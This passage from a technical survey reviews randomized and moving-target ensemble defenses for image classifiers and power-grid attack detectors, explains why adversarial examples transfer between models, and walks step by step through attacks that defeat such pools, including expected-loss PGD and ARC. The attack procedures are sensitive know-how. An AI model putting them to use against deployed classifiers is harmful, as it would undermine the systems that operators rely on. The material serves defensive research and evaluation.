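where N(i) is the number of images that fool student i and N(i → j) is how many of those also fool student j. For one-step attacks on CIFAR-10, giving each student its own altered training data lowered the average from 0.95 to 0.86. For handwritten digits it fell from 0.88 to 0.80. Stronger noise in the weights generally lowers it further, at some cost in accuracy. Adversarial training also lowers it, but it works best if some students go without it. In pools of four, the average was highest with no adversarially trained students and lowest with two or three. It rose part of the way back with four, because the students had become more alike.

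### Switching inside one network

A pool can also be built into one network. In *Block Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) train five networks separately, cut each in two and discard the upper parts. They connect the five lower parts, called channels, to one new upper part and retrain the combined network so that the upper part learns to work with every channel. The system runs one randomly chosen channel for each query, so an answer takes no more computation than with an ordinary network.

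They ran the C&W attack on the five-channel switching network itself, so each step of the attack used whichever channel was active. The attack produced its chosen wrong label for 22.2% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 100% for an ordinary network. With nine channels the rate fell to 12.1%, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. They report no test in which the attacker averages the gradient over the channels, although an attacker who knows all the channels could easily do that.

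The 22.2% figure is also for small changes, with an average length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of 0.69. Changing every color value in one of these images by the usual 8/255 gives a length of 1.74.

In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) divide a network into blocks, put several channels in each block and randomly draw one channel per block for every query. Each path through the channels acts as one member of the pool. The developer first trains the channels of the first block as parts of complete networks and freezes them. The developer then trains the channels of the second block on top of them while the first block keeps switching, and repeats the process for each later block.

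The number of paths multiplies with each block, so three blocks of five channels each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 paths from only 15 trained parts. These paths overlap heavily. Each one shares at least one part with 60 of the other 124, and a set of paths with no parts in common can have at most five members. Even paths with no common parts are not fully independent, because each upper channel has learned to accept the output of every channel below it.

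The protection grows much more slowly than the number of paths. Wang and colleagues compared networks of the same total size that had one, two or three blocks of five channels. The table shows how often a PGD attack using the C&W loss succeeded on CIFAR-10.

| Blocks | Paths | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16.4% | 46.7% | 85.5% | 78.8% |
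| 2 | 25 | 10.0% | 35.6% | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 125 | 13.1% | 33.7% | 65.9% | 74.9% |

Going from 5 paths to 125 lowered the attack's success rate at 8/255 by about 20 points and clean accuracy by about four points. At 2/255, the network with 125 paths was slightly easier to fool than the one with 25.

The main tests used two blocks with up to 30 channels each, which gives up to 900 paths from 60 channels. At a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded 51.1% of the time, and PGD with the C&W loss succeeded 54.5% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Three other defenses that add randomness to a network failed every time at this budget. All the attacks aimed for one particular wrong category, which is harder than causing any error.

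Wang and colleagues also tried two attacks adapted to the switching. One averaged ten gradients at every step, each from a new random path, and was only slightly more successful than ordinary PGD. Using more than ten gradients made no clear difference. The other attacked a single fixed path and did worse than ordinary PGD, which makes sense because its images had to transfer to the other paths. Ordinary PGD already uses a different path at almost every step, so 100 steps should give it information about many of them.

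However, the PGD step size in these tests, listed as 0.1, may be too large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single step is about three times the entire budget of 8/255, so each step pushes every pixel to one edge of its allowed range, regardless of the previous steps. The final change would then depend only on the last gradient, which comes from one path, or from ten with averaging. That is enough against a fixed network, but against 900 paths the attack discards most of the information it could gather. The same attack with much smaller steps might succeed considerably more often.

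### Drawing several models for each query

Some designs combine the random draw with a vote or an average. In *Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the defender keeps a library of networks with different architectures. Most of them were trained to classify images with random noise of various strengths added, a method called smoothing. For each query, the system randomly decides whether to use one, two or three networks, then picks their architectures and noise levels and adds up their outputs.

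Qin and colleagues tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The best informed attacker had the whole library and could see which networks were active at each step, but not which would come next. A less informed attacker had half the library and attacked all of its networks together. When any error counted as success, the less informed attacker did about as well as the best informed one, and better with PGD. Attacking whichever networks are active at each step therefore seems a poor use of complete knowledge. An attack averaged over the whole library would probably have been stronger than either, but they did not test one.

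They also found that the variety of architectures matters more than the number of possible draws. When they filled the library with a single architecture, trained in different ways and at different noise levels, the random draw became easier to attack and in some tests did worse than a fixed ensemble without smoothing. Drawing six to eight networks at a time instead of one to three also weakened the defense, since large draws resemble each other more.

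*HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) trains ten networks of different types and sizes, draws four for each input and takes a majority vote. The system that Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues published in 2026 also uses several models per query. In Tahayori and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, tweets, network connections and heartbeat recordings, *HybridMTD* held up better under attack than a single model or one drawn for each input.

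The HybridMTD paper cites the 210 possible sets of four networks from a pool of ten as a source of unpredictability. In its white-box tests, the attacker knows all ten networks, chooses four and looks for a change that fools them all. The defender draws the same four in only one of 210 queries on average, but the attacker doesn't need an exact match. Suppose the change leads the attacker's four networks to the same wrong answer and doesn't transfer to the other six. The defender draws at least three of the fooled networks 11.9% of the time, and the attacker wins the vote. In another 42.9% of draws, exactly two are fooled and the vote is tied. HybridMTD breaks ties at random, so the attacker wins a third of the time overall.

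An attacker who knows all ten networks also has no reason to attack only four of them. A change that makes nine of them give the same wrong answer defeats all 210 sets. The tests did not include an attack on the whole pool, so they give little evidence of how often such a change exists.

### A pool that changes along with the power grid

Power grid operators estimate the grid's state from meter readings. An attacker who falsifies the readings consistently can pass the standard check for faulty data, so researchers have trained neural networks to detect such attacks. The attacker can then adjust the false readings slightly to fool the network as well. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) defend against this with a pool of ten networks, based on Morphence. They make each network by changing each weight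 of a base model by up to 10% and retraining the copy on attacks of a different size. They also adversarially train some of the copies, then combine the outputs of all ten by vote.

The attacks were computed on the base model. On a simulated 14-node grid, a pool with six adversarially trained copies detected 94.2% of them, while an fMTD-style pool detected 84.4%. Making the adversarially trained pool took 3,832 seconds, or a little over an hour.

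The second design changes the grid as well as the networks. Special devices alter the reactance of some transmission lines, which affects how power flows through the grid. The operator then retrains the base model for the new settings and makes new copies from it. With small changes to the lines and only one adversarially trained copy, this system detected more than 99% of attacks. It took 1,551 seconds to prepare and raised the cost of running the grid by 0.1%. Changing the lines by the same amount without retraining any networks detected only 9% of attacks.

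The attacker in these tests knows the old line settings and the old base model. This is a reasonable assumption if the operator changes the settings every few hours, before an attacker can work out the new ones. Changing the settings also helps the defender because false readings that fit the old grid no longer fit the new one. Image classifiers lack this advantage, since the owner of a road-sign classifier, for example, can't change what stop signs look like.

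The timing figures also show why it is hard to keep the query limit low. A pool with five adversarially trained copies takes about 3,370 seconds to make on the 14-node grid and answers a query in about an eighth of a millisecond. By the inequality for Morphence, a system with one pool in reserve and a constant stream of queries would have to let each pool answer about 27 million queries. The grid avoids this problem because its operator can wait hours between renewals, but a busy online service with similar networks would need many more pools or much faster training.

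### Which model did the attacker see?

The white-box tests of these designs gave the attacker very different amounts of information.

| Design | What is random | What the attacker knows | What the attack was computed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMTD | Noise in the weights, retraining | Base model, training data, method | Base model |
| Morphence and Morphence-2.0 | Noise in the weights, changes to the training data | Base model | Base model |
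| Block switching | Channel, for each query | All weights | The switching network |
| Hierarchical random switching | One channel per block, for each query | All weights | The switching network, or one fixed path |
| Stochastic ensemble smoothing | Number and choice of networks, for each query | At most, the whole library and the current draw | Changing draws, or half the library together |
| HybridMTD | Four of ten networks, for each input | All ten networks | Four networks chosen by the attacker |
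| Power-grid pool | Noise in the weights, training data | Old base model and line settings | Old base model |

Chen and colleagues report that four fixed defenses, including two kinds of adversarial training, detected none of the attacks, but those defenses faced an attacker who knew their current weights, while the pool faced one who knew only the base model. The Morphence comparison probably has the same flaw, because an adversarially trained network would be very unlikely to score 0% against C&W images made for a different network. Some of the pool's apparent advantage in both cases therefore comes from keeping its weights secret, and a fixed model with secret weights would get some of the same benefit.

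## Why does an input that fools one model often fool the others?

In the tests of changing pools, transfer rates ranged from 7% for Song and colleagues' C&W images on a new road-sign network to 86% for one-step images between Morphence's CIFAR-10 students. Both results have much the same explanation, which is that classifiers trained for one task tend to rely on the same fragile patterns in the data and so change their answers at nearly the same points. A change to an image that is just large enough to fool one model may not fool the next, but a larger one usually fools both.

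### Fragile features that many models learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the weakness comes from the data rather than from a fault in any particular model. They call any function f that turns an input into a number a feature. In a two-way task with labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

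E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is also robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small for people to notice. A faint texture that is common in photographs of cats might be one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features. Two networks trained on the same task will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses those will fool both.

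To test whether adversarial changes carry real information about the categories, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong. They took each CIFAR-10 image, picked a category at random and altered the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to that category. They then gave the image that category as its label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images.

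The altered images may contain some visible traces of the new category, which would inflate the 63.3%. A second version deals with this by always pairing a category with the same wrong label, so that every dog becomes a "cat", for example. A network that learned what dogs look like from this set would label real dogs "cat". Accuracy on ordinary images was still 43.7%, which the network can only have reached by learning from the small alterations.

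Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network architectures on the second set, made with a network called ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on ordinary images after this training, the more often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This supports their explanation, although five architectures is a small sample. Shared features are also not the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built some that don't transfer and found that a network can't learn the categories from them. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several groups who doubted the original experiments ended up replicating and extending them.

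*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers the limiting case in which two networks give the same output for every input. Any altered input that fools one must then fool the other, however different their internal workings. Attacks on one network's internal representations usually fail on the other, because the two can encode the same information differently. Experiments with image classifiers showed the same difference between the two kinds of attack. Changing a member's weights or internal structure therefore reduces transfer only if it also changes how that member classifies altered inputs.

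### Boundaries that lie close together

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its output changes from one category to another. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' boundaries in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They trained several kinds of model on handwritten digits and moved away from each test image in three directions: toward the nearest image of another category, toward an adversarial example, and at random. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either boundary.

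In tests with two neural networks, the first network's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. An attack that stops at 1.64 may well fail to fool the second network, but one that continues to about 2 usually will fool it. The attacks in these tests could move an input as far as 5. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap only to 0.63, but that was an early form of the training, and later forms make networks much harder to fool.

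Tramèr and colleagues also counted the directions in which an attack can succeed. A change to an input can fool a model if enough of it points along the loss gradient. If a fraction α of its length is enough, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular changes will work, which is 25 when α is 0.2. For one pair of fully connected networks, they found 44 directions per image that fooled the first network, 25 of which also fooled the second. Random combinations of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, the counts fell to 15 and 2, but random combinations still fooled them 80% and 63% of the time. With so many directions available, an attacker has a good chance of finding one that fools several models.

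Some attacks don't use a model, so hiding the members' weights or which member is drawn doesn't protect against them. Tramèr and colleagues attacked classifiers that tell 3s from 7s by moving each image away from the average image of its own digit and toward the average of the other. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. A similar attack on Android malware detectors changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average and cut accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

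### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out how much of an attack on model A carries over to model B. Suppose the attacker may make a change of length ε and moves along A's loss gradient. For small changes, B's loss then rises by about

ε · ‖∇ℓ_B‖ · cos θ.

Here ‖∇ℓ_B‖ is the steepness of B's loss, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A direct attack on B would have an angle of zero, so cos θ is the share of that attack's effect that the attacker keeps by using A instead. The attack's success on B also depends on how much A's loss varies with the particular examples in its training data. If it varies a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk that only A has.

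The experiments used classifiers that tell 8s from 9s, with the target and the attacker's substitute trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. The cosine similarity between the two models' input gradients predicted transfer well. Attacks made on simpler, smoother substitutes transferred better than those made on complex ones, and a substitute trained on a fifth of the data was nearly as effective as one trained on all of it. An attacker who has copies of the models in a pool might therefore do best to start with the smoothest.

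Rashid and Such's Variety rule for StratDef relies on attacks transferring less between different kinds of model. Demontis and colleagues' results for random forests, which combine many decision trees, partly support this. Small changes to digit images, made to fool other models, often fooled the forests too. One tree classified a digit as an 8 whenever a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, so a tiny change to that pixel could change the tree's output. The forests resisted attacks much better on Android malware, because the attacker could add at most 30 features and seldom affected every tree.

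The formula predicts transfer less well for large image networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* and found that their gradients were nearly perpendicular, with cosines close to zero. The formula implies that almost no attacks should transfer between such networks, but attacks made for one network left the others with only 5% to 39% accuracy.

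The formula only holds for small changes, and these were large. The root-mean-square change was about 23 steps on the 255-step scale, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. Liu and colleagues also plotted where each of five networks stopped recognizing a photograph of a fish as it was changed along one network's gradient and one random direction. The five boundaries nearly coincided. The gradient at the original image is the best direction for a very short step, but it is a poor guide to where the boundaries lie further out.

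### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

In *TRS* (2021), Yang and colleagues bound transfer using both the similarity of the gradients and the smoothness of the models. Suppose an attacker wants models F and G to give the same chosen wrong label. The probability of success on a random input is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²],

where

- ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean inputs;
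- ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model has on any clean input when scored against the attacker's chosen label;
- ε is the perturbation budget, measured as a length;
- B is the steepest that either model's loss gets;
- S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at any input;
- β limits how fast the gradients change as the input moves, so a smaller β means a smoother model.

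The bound applies only if the denominator is positive. A similar bound covers attackers who will accept any wrong label. A companion result gives a lower bound on transfer, which rises as the models' gradients become more similar.

The square root is the share of the attacker's step that counts toward fooling each model when the step points halfway between the two gradients. That share is 1 if the gradients are identical and still 0.71 if they are perpendicular. Reducing S from 1 to 0 therefore lowers the expression in parentheses only from 2 to 1.71, or by about 15%, while halving B, the steepness, halves the whole term.

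The bound should also hold for an attack aimed at both models together, because the argument relies on no direction being close to two dissimilar gradients at once. But the bound is of little use for calculating how safe a real pool is, since S and β depend on the worst case over all possible inputs.

Smoothness matters because two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have nearly the same boundary, if their boundaries zigzag in short stretches. Such boundaries are like two fences that cross a field from west to east, one running northeast wherever the other runs southeast. The fences are always at right angles to each other, but someone who walks north will soon cross both. The gradient gives only the direction straight across the nearest stretch of fence. In a smooth model the stretches are long and straight, so that direction stays informative for the whole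 walk.

Yang and colleagues trained averaged ensembles on handwritten digits. When they penalized only similar gradients between the models, accuracy was 66.2% under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.1, but 0.0% under PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step. Adding a penalty for lack of smoothness raised accuracy under PGD to 93.0%.

### Low transfer does not rule out a joint perturbation

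Low transfer means that an attack made for A usually misses B. It doesn't mean that no single change fools both.

Suppose model A misclassifies an image once its first pixel becomes 3 steps brighter, and model B misclassifies it once the second pixel does. An attack made for A changes only the first pixel and an attack made for B changes only the second, so neither attack transfers to the other model. But brightening both pixels by 3 steps fools both models.

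Whether the attacker can change both pixels enough depends on how the budget is measured. If it limits each pixel separately, as 8/255 does, changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the other can change. Any budget large enough to fool one model is then large enough to fool both, and switching randomly between them gives no protection. If the budget limits the total length of the change, changing both pixels by 3 requires a length of √(3² + 3²), or 4.24. An attacker with a budget between 3 and 4.24 can fool either model but not both at once, so choosing between the models with equal probability cuts the success rate to a half. Ten models that each depend on a different pixel would raise the required length to 9.5, but with a limit per pixel they would be no harder to fool than one.

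Tramèr and colleagues built a case like this with real images. They altered the two center pixels in pictures of 3s and 7s so that the pair had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this difference, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and separate the digits perfectly. Before the alteration, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, ordinary gradient attacks still fooled the linear model and changes to the center pixels fooled the quadratic model, but neither attack fooled the other model. Combining the two changes fooled both, yet a table of transfer rates, like the one MTDeep uses to set its odds, would make this pair look like an excellent pool.

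Joint attacks also work on large networks. Liu and colleagues altered 100 images to fool four of their five ImageNet networks at once, leaving out a different network each time. The table gives the percentage of altered images that the left-out network still classified correctly.

| Network left out | Most effective attack made for one other network | Attack made for the other four |
|---|---|---|
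| ResNet-152 | 19 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 13 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 17 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 19 | 6 |
| GoogLeNet | 5 | 5 |

The joint attacks did at least as well in every case, with smaller changes of about 17 steps instead of 23. They also fooled all four of the networks they were made for on every image, so drawing among those four at random would have protected none of the images. A change of 17 steps is still about twice the usual budget of 8/255, so the result doesn't establish that joint perturbations are as common within that budget.

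Getting several models to give the same wrong label is harder than getting each to give any wrong label. When the attacker chose the label in advance, attacks made for one network produced that label on another at most 4% of the time. Attacks made jointly for several networks produced it on the left-out network 11% to 46% of the time, but with changes of about 30 steps. The difficulty helps a majority vote somewhat, because an attacker defeats the vote more easily when the fooled models agree on a wrong answer. It doesn't help when a single model is drawn at random, since any wrong answer from that model is enough for the attacker.

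### Attacks that stop early and attacks that push on

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, argue that defenders shouldn't assume that adversarial inputs will transfer between models. They trained pools of up to 50 networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. The attacker had full access to one network, and the system answered with another drawn at random. They used the C&W attack, which has a confidence setting. At zero, the attack stops as soon as the attacked network gives the chosen wrong label, while higher settings require that label to win by a wider margin.

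The table shows the length of the change and the drawn network's accuracy, in percent, for pools of 50.

| Confidence | CIFAR-10: length | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Digits: length | Digits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 84.6 | 0 | 99.3 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 80.7 | 1.59 | 95.2 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 76.3 | 1.91 | 92.5 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 72.7 | 2.21 | 82.5 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 57.5 | 2.84 | 59.6 |

At zero confidence, the attack hardly transfers. At a confidence of 20, it fools the randomly drawn network on about two-fifths of the digits. Even at that confidence, the change to the CIFAR-10 images is below the usual limit of 1.74 in length, so an attacker could make larger changes without exceeding it.

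The attacked network got nearly every image wrong, so the small variation between runs suggests that the system never drew it in these tests. With a pool of ten, the system would draw it a tenth of the time. Zhou and colleagues measured 81.6% accuracy for a pool of ten at zero confidence on CIFAR-10, again apparently without drawing the attacked network. Including those draws would lower the accuracy to about 73%.

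Zhou and colleagues found that attacks transferred more often between their road-sign networks than between the networks in their other pools. They attribute this to the road-sign networks' weights, which varied less. This may be part of the reason, but as *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* points out, networks that look very different inside can still compute the same function.

The researchers then gave the attacker more information. They picked ten networks at random from a pool of 100 and made an attack against all ten together. When the same ten answered by majority vote, the attack succeeded almost every time. When the system drew a new random ten, which on average shared only one network with the first group, it resisted the attack with the attack's confidence setting at zero. Redrawing helped less at higher confidence settings, especially from 10 upward.

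From a setting of 5 upward, one network from the new group also did better than the majority vote of all ten. This is expected once an attack fools more than half the networks.

High-confidence attacks on ten networks distort the images visibly, so some of the errors may come from the distortion rather than from weaknesses the networks share. However, Zhou and colleagues never attacked all 100 networks at once. Their argument against assuming that attacks transfer applies to an attacker who wants the smallest possible change. An attacker with a fixed budget has no reason to stop early, and the definition of adversarial risk assumes that attackers use whatever the budget allows.

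### Which models share the most weaknesses

Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2021. Newer work supports the idea that models share features and shows more clearly which models share them.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer depends strongly on how the two detectors are related. Shared pretraining, the general training a network receives before its developer adapts it to a task, is associated with more transfer. Shared architecture matters more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data matter more for another, so a defender who measures transfer with only one attack may miss a weakness that another would exploit. Designs like fMTD and Morphence may be especially prone to transfer because they make every member from the same base model.

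Related architectures can share weaknesses too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between smaller and larger versions of the same design, even with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues had not found this pattern among their networks. Attacks made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than attacks made for the other two ResNets did.

Adversarial training makes each member harder to fool, but it can also make the members more alike. According to *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained networks learn to focus on the same meaningful parts of an image, so an attack that disrupts those parts for one network also works on others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different networks are sensitive to. The similarity was consistently positive between adversarially trained networks, even with different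 architectures, but close to zero if one or both networks were trained normally. Attack transfer followed the same pattern, and plain PGD transferred between adversarially trained networks about as well as the best attack designed for transfer.

This fits Amich and Eshete's results with pools of four students, where attacks transferred least when two or three students were adversarially trained and more when all four were. It conflicts with Sengupta's MNIST result, in which attacks rarely transferred between adversarially trained networks. But those networks were trained on one-step attacks, which gave little protection against PGD, so they may never have learned the robust features that the newer networks share.

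The evidence conflicts on whether attacks made for adversarially trained networks also work on ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* describes them as effective against many kinds of target, while *RobustBlack* (2024) finds that attacks on ordinary networks are less effective when the source network is adversarially trained. If transfer between the two kinds is low, mixing them could make a pool look more diverse, but the ordinary members would still be easy to fool with attacks made for them. An attacker could try to combine those attacks with a change that fools the adversarially trained members.

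### Why different software is a poor comparison

The network security assumption that an attack on one configuration will fail on another is reasonable for Okhravi and colleagues' pool of web servers, which includes Microsoft's server and Apache. Different programmers wrote the two, so a mistake in one may not appear in the other, and an exploit for that mistake may not work on both.

Classifiers for the same task get their weaknesses largely from the training data they share. Retraining a network from new random weights changes the details of what it learns, much as rewriting a program changes its code, but the network still learns many of the same predictive patterns. The comparison with software would hold better if each model relied on different patterns. Even then, an attacker who knew each model's patterns could alter them together, as with Tramèr and colleagues' two digit classifiers.

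Vulnerabilities caused by non-robust features are also harder to fix than software security flaws, which a company can usually repair without making the program worse at its job. Non-robust features help the classifier get ordinary inputs right, so training it to ignore them can reduce its accuracy.

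## How can an attack on a random pool be found, and why did tests miss it?

Liu and colleagues' attacks on four networks at once show that joint perturbations exist, but a tester still has to find them. An attack on a pool can fail because the pool is robust or because the attack is poor, and the measured accuracy can't distinguish the two. Any attack therefore gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The attack that seemed most suitable for random pools set this limit too high, by about 20 percentage points in the best-known case.

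### Averaging over the draw

A random defense disrupts PGD because each step follows the gradient of a randomly drawn member, so a step may partly undo the one before it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend averaging the gradient over the randomness before each step, which is called expectation over transformation. This and similar methods broke most of the defenses of the time.

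If a defense adds random noise to the image, the attacker has to estimate the average from a sample of draws, and a small sample can mislead the attack. A pool has a finite number of members, so an attacker who knows their probabilities can compute the average exactly:

Σᵢ αᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(x + δ, y),

where ℓᵢ is the loss of member i. PGD with this gradient is called expected-loss PGD. Each step takes one gradient per member, which is easy for a pair of networks but slow for Wang and colleagues' switching network with its 900 paths.

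Using the exact average loss removes the sampling error, but the attacker's goal is to cause wrong answers. The loss also rises when a member becomes less sure of a right answer or more sure of a wrong one, and neither change helps the attacker.

### A direction between two boundaries

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) explains the problem using linear classifiers, which have flat decision boundaries. Suppose the system picks model A or model B with equal probability, and the attacker may make a change of length 1. The input is at (0, 0). Model A is wrong once the first coordinate passes 0.8, and model B is wrong once the second coordinate does. The two boundaries are perpendicular, and each is 0.8 from the input.

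The two models' gradients are perpendicular and equal in length, so their average points along the diagonal between them. A change of length 1 in that direction ends at (0.71, 0.71), short of both boundaries, so both models are still right and the tester records 100% accuracy. But an attacker who ignores B and moves to (1, 0) fools A, which answers half the queries. Fooling both models would take a change to (0.8, 0.8), whose length of 1.13 exceeds the budget. The true robust accuracy on this input is therefore 50%.

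If each boundary is 0.6 away, the point (0.71, 0.71) is past both, so the averaged attack finds a joint perturbation and the measured accuracy of 0% is correct. In this example the test is wrong only when the distance is between 0.71 and 1, because the attacker can then reach either boundary but not both at once.

A better search would not necessarily get the averaged attack off the diagonal. Suppose each model gives the right answer a probability of 83% at the original input, and its log-odds fall by 2 for each unit of distance toward its boundary. At (0.71, 0.71), both models give the right answer 55%, and the average loss is 0.60. At (1, 0), A gives it only 40% and so gets the answer wrong, but B still gives it 83%, and the average loss is 0.55. The average loss is higher at the point that fools neither model, so even a perfect search for the highest loss would end there. If the models'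 confidence changed much more steeply, an attack that started from a random point could move toward one boundary and reach the 50% success rate.

The same thing can happen with any number of linear classifiers. If the labels are +1 and −1 and member i has the weight vector wᵢ, the averaged gradient is

−y Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ,

where λᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the wrong label. A single linear classifier with weights Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ would have a gradient in the same direction. At every step, expected-loss PGD is in effect attacking this one classifier, which may not be in the pool at all.

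The formula also shows that the attack weights the pool's members poorly. A member that is already badly fooled has a λᵢ close to 1, so it gets nearly the maximum weight. The attacker still needs to fool the members that are confident of the right answer, but these get small weights.

In an extreme case, the gradients cancel. Suppose the input is midway between two parallel boundaries, so that moving left fools one model and moving right fools the other. The averaged gradient is zero, so the attack never moves. Dbouk and Shanbhag use this case to prove that expected-loss PGD is inconsistent, meaning that it can fail to find an adversarial perturbation even when one exists and every member classifies the original input correctly. The proof requires the attack to start exactly midway, since from anywhere else it would move toward the nearer boundary. The attack therefore has no guarantee of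 success, but the proof doesn't show how often it fails on real networks.

### ARC: one member at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers) that never averages gradients. For linear classifiers it works as follows.

1. Start with no perturbation, and take the members in order of probability, with the most likely first.
2. Compute the shortest path from the original input to the current member's boundary. For a linear classifier there is an exact formula.
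3. Add a step in that direction to the perturbation found so far, then rescale the result to length ε.
4. Compute the pool's accuracy at the new point, weighting each member by its probability. Keep the new perturbation if the accuracy has not gone up, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next member, until every member has had one turn.

The length of the step matters because rescaling shrinks it. If the boundary is within the budget, ARC uses a step of length

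β = d · ε/(ε − ζ) + ρ,

where ζ is the distance from the original input to the boundary, d is the distance from the current perturbed point to the boundary, and ρ is a small margin, set at 0.05ε. This is always long enough for the rescaled perturbation to fool the member.

In the example with boundaries 0.8 away, ARC first moves to (1, 0) and fools A. It then adds a step of 4.05 toward B's boundary and rescales to (0.24, 0.97), which fools B but no longer fools A. Accuracy is 50% at both points, so ARC reaches the correct answer.

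Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for pools of binary linear classifiers, meaning that if every member classifies the original input correctly and some allowed perturbation fools at least one member, ARC will find a perturbation that fools at least one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ARC will find the perturbation that fools the most members. In a pool of ten equally likely members, ARC could satisfy the theorem by fooling one and leaving the accuracy at 90%, even if another perturbation would fool all ten.

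This gap appears in the example with boundaries 0.6 away. ARC again starts at (1, 0) and fools A. The step toward B is now 1.55 long, and rescaling gives (0.54, 0.84). That fools B, but A's boundary is at 0.6, so A is right again. ARC ends with an accuracy of 50%, while the simple averaged attack finds the true accuracy of 0%. ARC fails because its step length is chosen to be safe in every case and is longer than necessary here. Each attack therefore succeeds in the case where the other fails. A tester can run both on every image and count the lower accuracy, since a real attacker could do the same.

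### ARC for deep networks

A deep network's boundaries are curved, so ARC treats each network as linear close to the current point. For a network that currently gives label m, it computes the gap between the score for m and the score for each other label j, and the gradient of that gap. Dividing the size of the gap by the size of the gradient gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary with label j. ARC picks the nearest boundary and steps toward it, much as DeepFool does for a single network.

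The estimate is reliable only near the point where it is made, so ARC limits each move to a radius η and passes over all the members many times. Within a pass, it combines the steps for different members as the linear version does, keeps the total change within the budget and checks the pool's accuracy after each step. Repeated passes can also find a joint perturbation that a single pass would miss.

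Dbouk and Shanbhag used 20 passes for small images and 50 for ImageNet. With a limit on each pixel, ARC worked best when η was as large as the whole budget. Checking every label is slow when there are many, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, checking only four made the attack more than 14 times faster without weakening it. The consistency theorem doesn't apply to deep networks, so the evidence that ARC works on them comes from experiments.

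### Boosted adversarial training and its claimed gain

The most important of those experiments concerned boosted adversarial training (BAT), which Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proposed after proving that a random mixture can beat any single classifier when attacks carry a penalty. BAT makes a pool of two networks:

1. Adversarially train the first network.
2. Alter the training images to fool that network, and keep their correct labels.
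3. Train the second network on the altered images in the ordinary way.
4. Draw the first network for most queries and the second for the rest. In the main results the split was 80% to 20%.

The second network learns to classify images that fool the first, but its training does not protect it from attacks aimed at it. When Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked second networks directly, the networks' accuracy fell to zero or almost zero on every dataset. BAT relies on the attacker being unable to fool both networks with the same change to an image.

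Pinot and colleagues reported that the pair classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40% and 26%. The pair also did better on CIFAR-10 under a C&W attack adapted to the pool, with 53% against 35% when the change could have a length of up to 0.8. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell only from 83% to 80%.

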